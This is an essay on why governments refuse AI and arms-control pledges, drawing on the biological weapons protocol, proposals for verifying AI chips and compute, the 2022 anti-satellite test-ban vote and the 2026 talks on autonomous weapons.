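The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no means of verification. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to strengthen it, according to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. By July 2001 most of the roughly 55 countries taking part had accepted the chairman's compromise text as the basis for a final decision. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text, and the talks collapsed. They might have stalled anyway, because some other governments were holding out for concessions.

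The United States said that the proposed biological weapons protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk, according to the Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) reports that American officials also worried about their defences against biological attack and about existing export controls.

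The same checks can be both too weak and too intrusive. A state may need 6 on the 0 to 10 scale, receive 3 and still lose secrets it must protect. This is likely in biotechnology, because a laboratory that develops a vaccine uses much of the same equipment as one that makes a weapon. Inspectors could therefore learn a lot about legitimate work without finding out whether someone was cheating.

This time the militarily stronger state was the one that feared exposure. The United States was far more open than the Soviet Union in most fields, but it had a lot to hide in this one because it had a large biodefence programme and a valuable biotechnology industry. Its caution predated 2001. According to a study cited by Coe and Vaynman, Washington opposed stronger checks in 1991 primarily to protect its biodefence programme, although it had recently discovered an enormous Soviet weapons programme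 that inspections might have helped it monitor.

The 2001 case shows why we shouldn't assume that China or Russia would always lose more from inspection. China probably has more to lose from inspection of nuclear forces, because its arsenal is smaller and depends more on concealment, but American laboratories may have more secrets worth stealing in advanced AI software. A single inspection of AI in nuclear command could involve both kinds of secret, so each government might sincerely believe that the other was gaining more.

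### Why a pledge without inspectors still raises the fear

A promise that requires no inspections today may lead to demands for them later. A signatory accused of a breach can't clear itself without revealing how its systems work, whereas a state that never signed can more easily say that its systems are nobody else's business.

Even a modest risk of a later demand for proof can outweigh the value of a modest promise. Suppose that signing would benefit a government by 1 unit, and that such a demand would harm it by 6 units, whether it complied or refused. It should sign only if it thinks the chance of a demand is below one in six.

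The Biological Weapons Convention is the nearest precedent. States joined a ban that had no verification, and began talks on adding it 23 years after the convention opened for signature. The human-control pledge has already moved slightly in the same direction, because Resolution 80/23 quoted the Lima sentence and called for voluntary reports. Voluntary reports are much less intrusive than inspection, but an official who worries about precedents would notice that a bilateral promise became part of a multilateral request within about a year.

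In the worst case, other governments treat a refusal to provide proof as evidence of guilt. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed UN inspectors at presidential palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding weapons programmes but also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed the inspectors because he feared for his own safety, and that senior American officials mistook the obstruction for proof that he was hiding weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but the United States invaded in 2003.

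Iraq had just lost a war and was under UN sanctions, so no nuclear-armed state should expect the same treatment. The American experience in 2001 is probably a better guide for a great power. Washington rejected the protocol but remained in the convention. Mahley told reporters that all 143 parties were still bound by the ban without a protocol, according to another Washington File (2001) report. The refusal drew criticism, but the United States kept its commitment without exposing its secrets to inspectors. A Chinese or Russian official could therefore sign a human-control pledge intending to refuse any later inspection. But the official would have to be confident that other governments would react to that refusal as calmly as most of them did to the American one.

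## Choose checks on AI that both sides could bear

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union found inspections they could both accept, once the Americans had a sensor that could distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones. Whether rival states can find acceptable inspections for AI depends on which systems they want to check.

Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips that run for months, in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Outsiders can observe much of this without access to the computers. The software that helps an officer interpret a missile warning may need only a few machines, and a state guards those machines more closely than almost anything else it owns. A human-control pledge covers this kind of software, but most research on verification is about the most capable models.

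### AI inside nuclear command

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", even with highly intrusive inspections. Inspectors on the ground would do little better than satellites, because they can't tell what a computer is doing without reading the code running on it. Even the code may not help much with machine learning, since a trained model's behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings that people can't translate into rules.

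Even if inspectors confirmed that a launch system waits for a leader's approval, they wouldn't know how long the leader has to decide or what other information is available. The article describes a hypothetical system that is fully automated from the satellites to the confident recommendation on the leader's desk. The leader still makes the decision, but knows only what the system has reported.

Inspectors could settle such questions only by learning which sensors the state relies on, what it counts as an attack and how it transmits orders. No nuclear-armed state could let a rival learn those things, which makes this the worst form of the transparency-security trade-off.

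"Unverifiable" here means that nobody could check with high confidence. A rival might still learn something, for example if a defector described a fully automated launch system or an intelligence agency found one. But the East German files show that such evidence may not emerge until an archive opens, which is too late for a government that wants reassurance this year.

The article recommends self-restraint instead, and offers six signs that a use of AI is less risky:

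- mistakes would do little harm
- companies already use something similar
- people have time to review the output
- they can compare it with known facts
- the rest of the system works without the AI
- an independent safeguard can limit the damage if it fails

Software that predicts which missile part will wear out does well on this list, while software that judges whether an attack has begun does badly. In November 1979, a training tape somehow ran on an American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Because the tape imitated an attack, an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported the attack as real. Only someone who looked beyond the sensors could tell the difference.

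A rival can't check whether a state follows these criteria, but the two governments could compare lists of the uses they consider too dangerous without giving each other access to any system. That would be a confidence-building measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) suggests using such measures while governments are still working out what they want from military AI.

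### Checks on large-scale AI development

Verification has better prospects for large-scale development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in two. A state first has to establish that its rival's declared work follows the rules, which means confirming that each model came from the process its owner described and has the required properties. It then has to establish that the rival is doing no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

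One paper describes six largely independent layers of checks: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had only a 40% chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were unrelated, together they would detect about 95% of violations. In practice, their failures would be related, since whistleblowers and interviewees may fear the same government.

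*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews many of the same methods. The following comparison draws on both reports.

| Check | What it can show | What it may reveal | Who bears the burden | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips and data centres | How much computing power a state admits to having | Size and location of its AI industry | Owners, who keep the registers | Possible now, but needs another check behind it |
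| Physical inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Hardware and site security | The host state | Could begin at once |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Its general location | Chipmakers and owners | Needs more secure chips |
| Monitoring devices in or beside chips | What the chips are computing | Models, data and code, if the device is insecure | Chipmakers and data centres | Years of research for most versions |
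| Re-running recorded work | Whether the records are true | Little, if both sides trust the computers used | Both states, which must build trusted sites | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Whatever the staff know | Staff, who risk punishment | Soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Almost any violation | Whatever the agency finds | The state that collects it | In use already |

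Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to confirm that they stay there. Physical access can often make up for missing technology, so governments could start soon if they wanted to. But the most readily available method is also among the most intrusive.

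A state can also check roughly where a rival's chip is without sending anyone into the building. Servers in known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the area. But this check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

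**Monitoring.** To learn what chips are being used for, a state needs a device that observes the work. A chip could log traces of its own activity for confidential analysis, or a network tap could compare the data passing between chips with the declared use. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

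They also describe a cruder method that reveals less. Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips so that, for example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions, but it couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not the code. However, the owner could no longer use the chips for other purposes.

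Under "compute accounting", a data centre records what its chips have done, and a verifier re-runs samples of that work on computers both sides trust. If the results match, the verifier knows the record is accurate without the owner having to hand over the model.

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 2 million chip-hours, and one site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. If the checks account for 6 million chip-hours of permitted work, the remaining 1.2 million are too few for a forbidden run. But five such sites would leave 6 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for a forbidden run split across them. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained chip-hours across the whole country, and Scher and Thiergart count progress in training across many sites among the main difficulties.

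Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them close to ready. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Such programmes may revive the American fear of one-sided detection, because an engineer in California risks less by speaking than an engineer in a closed state. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission, but they can't easily show third parties how they know about them.

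The more technical layers won't be dependable until researchers solve the problems both reports list, so an agreement signed next year would have to rely mainly on inspectors, staff and spies. Baker and colleagues' system covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so even a perfect version could miss a warning program trained on a small cluster. It also wouldn't show who decides to launch.

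### The H20 dispute and American chip-tracking plans

Location signals are the least intrusive of the technical checks, but they have already caused a dispute. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, told Reuters he was planning a bill to track advanced AI chips after their sale and to stop them from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act, which eight House members introduced on 15 May, would make companies such as Nvidia build location checks into their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

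On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip it had weakened to satisfy American export rules. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking and claims that the technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 could be located or shut down in this way. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

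The accusation may have been wrong about the H20, but it fairly described what Foster had said he wanted. The bill was milder. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that the draft did not mandate kill switches and that it banned features that could disable a chip "without due process", though a Chinese buyer would notice that this meant American due process.

Beijing may also have had a commercial motive, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The same doubt applies to Washington, which has barred new Huawei telecommunications equipment from the American market on security grounds. Neither government would accept hardware that sent information to the other, however that hardware was labeled.

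#### Where the plans stand in late 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, quotes the bill's terms. The Commerce Department would have a year to start requiring a security mechanism on exported chips, and could choose among several, including location signals and periodic audits. In November, Congress was still negotiating over whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, with the final text due in December.

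American companies have disputed whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips.

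Nvidia then acted before Congress did, announcing on 30 November that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its location software, Fleet Intelligence (Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and the Commerce Department uses its records in audits. Nvidia said the purpose was to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Three days later, senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling to China (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

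Chip-tracking technology is no longer hypothetical, though its value for enforcement remains uncertain. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September, compared tracking methods on accuracy, security, verifiability and repeatability. It favoured timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads. The cost would be "feasible but non-trivial", and the method has shortcomings that CSET thinks have received too little attention.

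CSET also recommends that an outside organisation, certified by the US Commerce Department, run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This might satisfy an American chipmaker's competitors, but Beijing would have no say in choosing the organisation.

All these plans enforce American export controls, so China would accept the scrutiny and get nothing in return. Under a mutual agreement, chips in Texas would have to answer the same signals as chips in Guizhou, and both governments would choose who ran the servers. The H20 dispute is therefore good evidence that China will resist one-sided tracking, but weak evidence of how it would treat a reciprocal check. The dispute may still have made Chinese officials less willing to accept a reciprocal check, because they first encountered the technology as a way to keep chips from them. One-sided tracking could also reduce what a later agreement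 could cover. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* presents the argument that foreign governments may come to distrust tracked chips and turn away from American technology.

### Who builds the monitoring device

A state that doubts its rival's hardware could ask to help build it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes three ways to create a monitoring processor that rivals might trust.

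The quickest way to get a device both sides could trust is to let international experts examine an existing security chip. Either side may still suspect the chip afterward, since people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The two sides could instead design a new device together, with each justifying every choice it makes so that an odd one stands out.

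The third way requires the least cooperation. Each bloc makes its own processor to the same specification, all the data passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the overhead from, say, 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. This design addresses the fear of secret access better than the fear of remote shutdown, because anyone who could make the two processors disagree could stop the chip.

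A sound design helps only if the factory follows it, so Aarne and Petrie would station representatives of each bloc at the production sites and test a random sample of finished devices. Testing one device in every thousand would give a 63% chance of picking at least one from a bad batch of 1,000, and a 95% chance with a batch of 3,000.

This arrangement moves much of the intrusion from the data centre to the factory. A military that would never let foreigners near its computers might tolerate them at a plant that makes only monitoring devices. The factory's owner would have to accept the intrusion, and for the most advanced chips the owner is usually a company in Taiwan, whose status the two governments dispute.

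### Can anyone count AI like missiles?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole project. Arms control, they argue, counts weapons and caps them, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, and the inventory looks the same to an inspector all day. They conclude that computing time, trained models and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". (By their own account, an AI model wrote most of the section that contains this argument.)

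The argument is strong when it concerns models. Fujimoto and Benz, who support arms control for military AI, concede much the same point. Nuclear verification relied on physical measurements that independent experts could repeat, and nobody has a comparable way to show in advance that an AI system won't cause harm. Researchers are studying what happens inside trained models, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

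Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects that a few factories make. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want Washington to control the supply of chips to its adversaries, including "the chips already in the wild", which requires some idea of where the chips are. If Washington can track hardware well enough to deny it to China, a jointly run system should be able to count at least some of it.

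The real disagreement is over how much anyone could learn from counting chips. A limit on computing power makes sense only while dangerous capabilities require large amounts of it. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing power, which Scher and Thiergart list among the core difficulties. Baker and colleagues add that a state could verify perfectly that a model used fewer operations than the limit and still not know whether the limit makes anyone safer. The count would have to be combined with tests of the models, and those tests are immature.

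Dodge and Hochberg also think that China would cheat while American courts held the United States to its word. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms treaties. But they describe the other parties as knowing about the German violations and lacking the will to respond. Better checks wouldn't have helped, so the German case shows a failure of enforcement and is little evidence of whether verification can work.

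These checks are useful even if much of the sceptical case is right. Counting chips can help verify a rule about very large training projects, but it is unsuited to rules about what a model does once it is running or who gives a nuclear order.

### Research that rivals could share

Most of the checks need years of development, and each side will trust them more if it has helped with the work. But joint research may also hand a rival useful technology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation in each of four areas of safety research would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do damage.

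They judged two areas less challenging than the others. One is research on verification. A method for confirming how much computing power a project used, for instance, probably doesn't make a model more capable. The other is shared protocols, such as safety procedures or standards for reporting accidents, which mostly contain what both sides already know.

Shared infrastructure and testing are the harder areas. Software for running safety experiments may also speed up ordinary development. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon can draw on secrets about the weapon. Safety methods can also improve the product directly, as when training a model on human feedback makes it both better behaved and more useful.

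Even the easier areas carry some risk. Engineers who design a check for advanced chips may need to know a lot about them, and a partner could try to plant a weakness in the shared tool. Bucknall and colleagues suggest using devices that don't depend on the chip's internal design, developing them openly, and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw. Protocols reveal less but are prone to political disputes, because governments use international standards to favour their own industries.

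These are the researchers' judgements about relative risk. They didn't measure how much capability any past project had transferred, or assess the benefits of each kind of cooperation. Their judgements have some historical support. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could do this because the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. Later in the Cold War the two countries worked together on methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests.

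An obvious first step for China and the United States is to agree on a definition of an AI incident, which Bucknall and colleagues include among the protocols rivals could write together. The channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 will need one, or each side will decide for itself which failures to report to the other. Writing the definition would not expose either side's models or command systems. It would also give officials some practice at agreeing on technical terms, since they have so far failed to agree on what "human control" means.

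## Tell the reasons for a refusal apart

The five explanations for a refusal predict different reactions to a revised offer, so making one can help tell them apart.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how a government with only one reason for refusing is expected to react when the proposer changes one thing at a time. If the government is expected to sign after the same change under two explanations, both cells have the same letter.

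| Reason for refusing | Narrower text | Neutral proposer | Concession elsewhere | No checks | Costly act by the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the forbidden option | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, unless it is very large | Signs and may cheat (A) | Signs if it only feared falling behind (B) |
| Hidden costs | Signs (C) | Refuses | Signs if it covers the loss (D) | Refuses | Refuses |
| Distrust | Refuses | Signs | Refuses | Refuses | Signs (B) |
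| Holding out for a price | Refuses | Refuses | Signs (D) | Refuses | Refuses and keeps waiting |
| Fear of exposure | Signs if there is less to check (C) | Refuses | Refuses | Signs (A) | Refuses |

Dropping the checks is the change most likely to mislead, because both a state that fears exposing its secrets and a state that plans to cheat undetected (A) would then sign. A less revealing check, like the missile sensor of 1987, would tell them apart, because the state that plans to cheat would still refuse. That check would also show whether a state that signed a narrower text had been worried about inspectors or about the wording (C).

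A concession can win over either a state that was holding out for one or a state that needed compensation for a real loss (D). Trying a narrower text first would help tell them apart, since better wording won't win over a state that is holding out. An act that requires a sacrifice can reassure either a distrustful state or one that wanted the weapon only in case its rival built it (B). A neutral proposer should be enough for the distrustful state but not for the one that wanted the weapon as a precaution.

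Neutral states usually bring their own wording and forum, though, as Mexico did with resolution 80/23, so this test is rarely clean.

Another refusal is less informative than a signature, because a refusal after any of these changes is expected under at least three of the five explanations. Suppose an official starts by giving each explanation a 20% chance. For simplicity, the official ignores the overlaps in the table and assumes that a state signs 80% of the time if a change removes its reason for refusing, and 10% of the time otherwise. If the state then refuses a narrower text, a neutral proposer and a concession, the chance that it wants the forbidden option rises only to 37.5%, the same as the chance that it fears exposure. If it also refuses a less revealing check, the chance that it wants the forbidden option reaches 53%, which still leaves a 47% chance that it has some other reason.

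A state that dislikes both the wording and the proposer will still refuse if only one of them changes, so a proposer should keep each improvement in place while trying the next.

### The anti-satellite test ban of 2022

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up from Earth to hit a satellite. Such tests scatter debris that endangers other spacecraft. The United States then asked the UN to call on every state to make the same promise. The offer resembled a human-control pledge because it required no money or inspectors and the United States had already made the promise alone.

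The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the American draft on 1 November by 154 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2022). SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests* reports that the full Assembly adopted it in December by 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. Of the only four countries that had ever carried out destructive anti-satellite tests, the United States voted yes, Russia and China voted no, and India abstained.

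Six days before the committee vote, Russia, China and five other states had called the pledge "a step in the right direction, although insufficient". They objected, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint statement on the initiative on undertaking political commitment* (2022), that states could still develop, build and use the missiles, and test them without destroying anything. States that already had the missiles could keep them, which would give them an advantage over the rest, mainly developing countries. The seven also complained that the text didn't define the weapons or provide for verification.

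PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, said more bluntly that the ban would let the Americans "strengthen themselves and weaken others", because the United States had already done all the tests it needed, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s military blasts US call to ban anti-satellite missile tests*. American testing had begun in 1959, and PLA Daily said no other country had tested more. Hong Yuan, a military commentator, added that the United States had other ways to attack satellites, such as the X-37B spacecraft.

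#### Which explanation fits?

PLA Daily complains that a ban is unfair, but if the United States has finished testing, a ban weakens China only if China may still want to test. The complaint about unfairness and the wish to keep the option of testing are then the same objection. China had also shot down one of its own satellites in 2007, so by the joint statement's reasoning, China and Russia belonged to the favoured group. Most of the developing countries that the pledge was supposed to disadvantage voted for it.

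The complaint that the text was incomplete doesn't predict how states voted either. Mexico regretted that the text contained no express prohibition, but voted yes. Sri Lanka objected that it left out production, research and use, and abstained. Cuba had similar objections and voted no. Russia and China may have meant what they said, but the text's incompleteness can't by itself explain a vote against it, since Mexico was able to accept it.

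Fear of exposure is the weakest explanation for the refusal. The text contained no checks on compliance, and its opponents complained about that. Other countries can also track the debris of a destroyed satellite from the ground, without entering anyone's territory.

Distrust is harder to rule out. On the same afternoon, the committee adopted a Russian draft on transparency in space without a vote. The American delegate said that the United States agreed to the draft but could not co-sponsor it, because its lead author was fighting an illegal war in Ukraine. This is unusually direct evidence, since governments seldom say in public that they support a text less because of who wrote it. There is no similar statement from Russia or China about the American draft.

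The United States also voted against a pledge that seemed to require little. The committee approved another Russian draft, on a promise not to be the first to place weapons in space, by 123 votes to 50, with the United States and most of its allies opposed. New Zealand explained that such a promise might imply that being the second to do so was acceptable. Russia, China and five partners had made much the same criticism of the American text, that it left the larger danger unaddressed.

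Russia and China said they wanted negotiations on a binding treaty that would keep weapons out of space and forbid the use of force against objects there. The United States voted against a Russian draft that would have set up an expert group to work on such a treaty. If the United States had offered those talks in return for the test ban and Russia and China had still refused, that would have been good evidence that they mainly wanted to keep testing.

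The United States meant its moratorium to set an example, but a rival that thought the Americans had finished testing would not have seen it as a sacrifice. A limit on one of the other systems Hong listed would have been harder to dismiss.

The most likely explanation is that both governments wanted to keep the option of testing and preferred to hold out for their own treaty. We can't tell from the record which reason mattered more, because Washington never changed the offer in a way that would distinguish the two reasons.

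### The autonomous-weapons talks of 2026

Lethal autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. States have discussed rules for them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Restricting these weapons is not an apparently cheap commitment, because the United States and Russia are known to be developing them. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reports that both had already rejected a binding agreement in 2021 and preferred a code of conduct. American opposition therefore began before the present administration.

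In October 2026 seven countries, including Mexico, Austria and Brazil, proposed negotiating a treaty text within a year. The Peruvian diplomat in charge of the subject suggested two years instead. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that on 29 October the disarmament committee in New York called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. China did not, so the case is more useful for understanding the United States and Russia than China.

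The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) sets out the positions before the final conference in Geneva. The United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing humanitarian law, which protects people in war, was sufficient. The Red Cross replied that this law does not adequately cover the specific risks of autonomous weapons. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate but leave the agreement's legal status open. Russia had not announced a position for the conference, though it had resisted binding rules before.

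#### A night of narrowing

Russia held up the opening day with a dispute about whether observers such as the European Union could speak. On the last night, the supporters of a treaty weakened their proposal again and again to win over Russia and the United States. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the successive drafts:

1. A protocol, meaning a new treaty under the convention.
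2. An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol.
3. The same instrument, without that presumption.
4. At about 2 a.m., a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open.
5. By 3:30 a.m., a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

Russia reportedly objected to the fourth draft because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference then agreed to the "elaborate" wording, with a target date of 2028. (Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome, so his account may be harsher on the two governments than theirs would be.)

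This is close to a test of the hidden-cost explanation, which fits Russia poorly. By the fourth draft, supporters had removed the requirement for a treaty, and consensus would still have let Russia block any result. Negotiating at all could still have set a precedent Russia didn't want. Most of the states behind the proposal are not Russia's military rivals, which is evidence against distrust of the proposer, though Russia may still distrust the wider group. ifeng's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) quotes a South Korean institute that attributes Russia's obstruction to distrust of Western-led rules, and America's to scepticism about international oversight of AI.

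Nobody is known to have offered Russia a concession or a costly act, so two columns of the table are empty. Fear of exposure explains little of Russia's refusal, because the mandate contained no inspections.

A delegation may also refuse because it lacks instructions to agree, a reason the table doesn't list. Russia's delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. If that was true, redrafting the proposal in the room could not have succeeded, and the proposers needed to approach Moscow weeks earlier. But a delegation can also say this to avoid giving its real reason, and this account is based on what delegates said in the corridors.

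#### The deletions of September

The American position looks like an objection to binding law, because the United States was willing to discuss guidelines, but it had earlier objected to parts of a non-binding text too. In September, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted from that text, including requirements that people review targets chosen by AI and that systems work in "predictable" and "reliable" ways. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relays these details from a Washington Post investigation.

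An objection to binding law does not directly explain deletions from a non-binding text. A worry about precedent might, because the seven countries later wanted treaty negotiations to build on that text. Alternatively, the United States may want the freedom to use weapons without such reviews.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive contained terms similar to those American diplomats removed. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the government had not published it by late September. If the new directive keeps human review, the deletions were probably about precedent or the forum. If it drops human review, the first explanation becomes much stronger. The directive will be better evidence than a speech in Geneva because outsiders will be able to read it.

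There is less evidence of this kind about Russia. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that in a UN debate in May 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations gave priority to human control but said that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". The remark is vague, but it is consistent with Russia wanting freedom to develop the weapons. None of this evidence transfers easily to nuclear command, because a state may want fast, autonomous drones without wanting to let software start a nuclear war.

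### Why China moved between 2023 and 2024

China turned down the American offer on nuclear command in November 2023, stayed out of the Seoul Blueprint in September 2024 and accepted the Lima sentence two months later. (Russia's absence from the Seoul list is not comparable, because the organisers had not invited it, as GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) notes.)

Just after Seoul, Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, said that "at this stage" Beijing was joining international discussions while avoiding specific commitments that might constrain it later. He also gave several other possible reasons for China's decision, and APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* reproduces his comments. We can test these reasons against Lima, because a reason that was still present when China signed can't have been enough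 to stop it.

| Possible reason for staying out of Seoul | Had it gone by Lima? |
|---|---|
| Avoiding commitments that limit future options | Partly, since the text covered only the nuclear decision |
| Protest at American controls on advanced chips | No |
| Fear of pressure to reveal nuclear forces and command systems | Not clearly |
| A mostly Western-led event, hosted by an American ally | Yes |
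| Reluctance to back a principle that Russia opposed | No, though Russia had no part in the talks |
| The Blueprint's other commitments on military AI | Yes |

Protest over chip controls is the weakest explanation for China's refusal, because the controls were still in force when China agreed in November 2024. Concern about pressure for transparency also looks insufficient, because a promise to the American president invites at least as many awkward questions about command systems as a promise in Seoul. The remaining explanations are the forum and the breadth of the text. Zhao found it hard to tell whether the nuclear sentence had been the main obstacle, since the Blueprint contained many other commitments that China was not ready to make.

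His central reading still holds if Beijing mostly wanted to stay free to use AI in conventional warfare. A promise about the launch decision would still let China use AI in drones, targeting and early warning. According to Zhao, Chinese nuclear experts had largely supported the principle of not letting AI authorise nuclear use, so it is unlikely that Beijing refused in order to keep that option.

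The table explains the refusal in Seoul better than the one in 2023. The 2023 offer came around a meeting of the two presidents, so a Western-led conference can't have been the problem, and as far as anyone knows the offer did not come with a long list of other commitments. The remaining possible reasons are its unpublished wording, its American authorship, and a need for more time.

#### Did officials simply need a year?

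A new commitment on nuclear command has to pass through the foreign ministry, the military and the Party leadership. Officials who first see a proposal shortly before a summit may refuse because nobody has authorised them to agree. If that happened in 2023, we would expect China to accept a similar text later without asking for much in return. The public record is consistent with this, since it shows no American concession on chips, Taiwan or nuclear policy accompanying the Lima sentence.

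The same delay could come from a state that holds out for better terms and then gives up. While it waits, that state would probably make demands, whereas a state that is still deciding would probably ask questions about the text. US and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, but neither side has published enough about the meeting to show which China did.

Lack of time is also a convenient explanation, because almost any late signature is consistent with it. It should not be accepted by default, but it requires the fewest assumptions about hidden motives. A proposer can easily allow for it by sending the text months before the summit and asking when an answer would be possible.

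#### Other Chinese views

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai gives a later view in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*. He sees China's November 2025 white paper as a move towards a more active role in arms control, and he wants the two presidents to reaffirm human control. He also recommends that they explore commitments not to interfere with the AI systems in each other's nuclear command and to ban nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms.

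Beijing's response to these ideas could help explain its refusals. A promise not to attack command systems would probably benefit the side with the smaller arsenal more. If Beijing showed interest in that promise but not in a ban on unmanned nuclear platforms, it would seem to worry mainly about a disarming strike, and it might want to keep such platforms as an option. If it welcomed both, that would weaken the case that it avoids nuclear AI commitments in general.

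Zhao and Jiang are well placed to know how Chinese specialists think, but neither claims to report what the leadership decided. Zhao works for an American institution. Jiang takes part in unofficial dialogues with Americans, and people who join these dialogues may favour agreement more than the officers who run China's nuclear forces do.

### What outsiders can learn without archives

A vote on a whole text shows whether a government can accept it, but seldom why. Votes on single paragraphs are more precise. In 2022 India voted for the Russian draft on placing weapons in space but against one paragraph of its preamble, because the paragraph contained the phrase "a community of shared future for humankind", which India considered political ideology. The vote on the whole draft would not have shown this objection. A sponsor who wants to know what governments object to in a human-control text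 could therefore ask for a separate vote on the human-control sentence.

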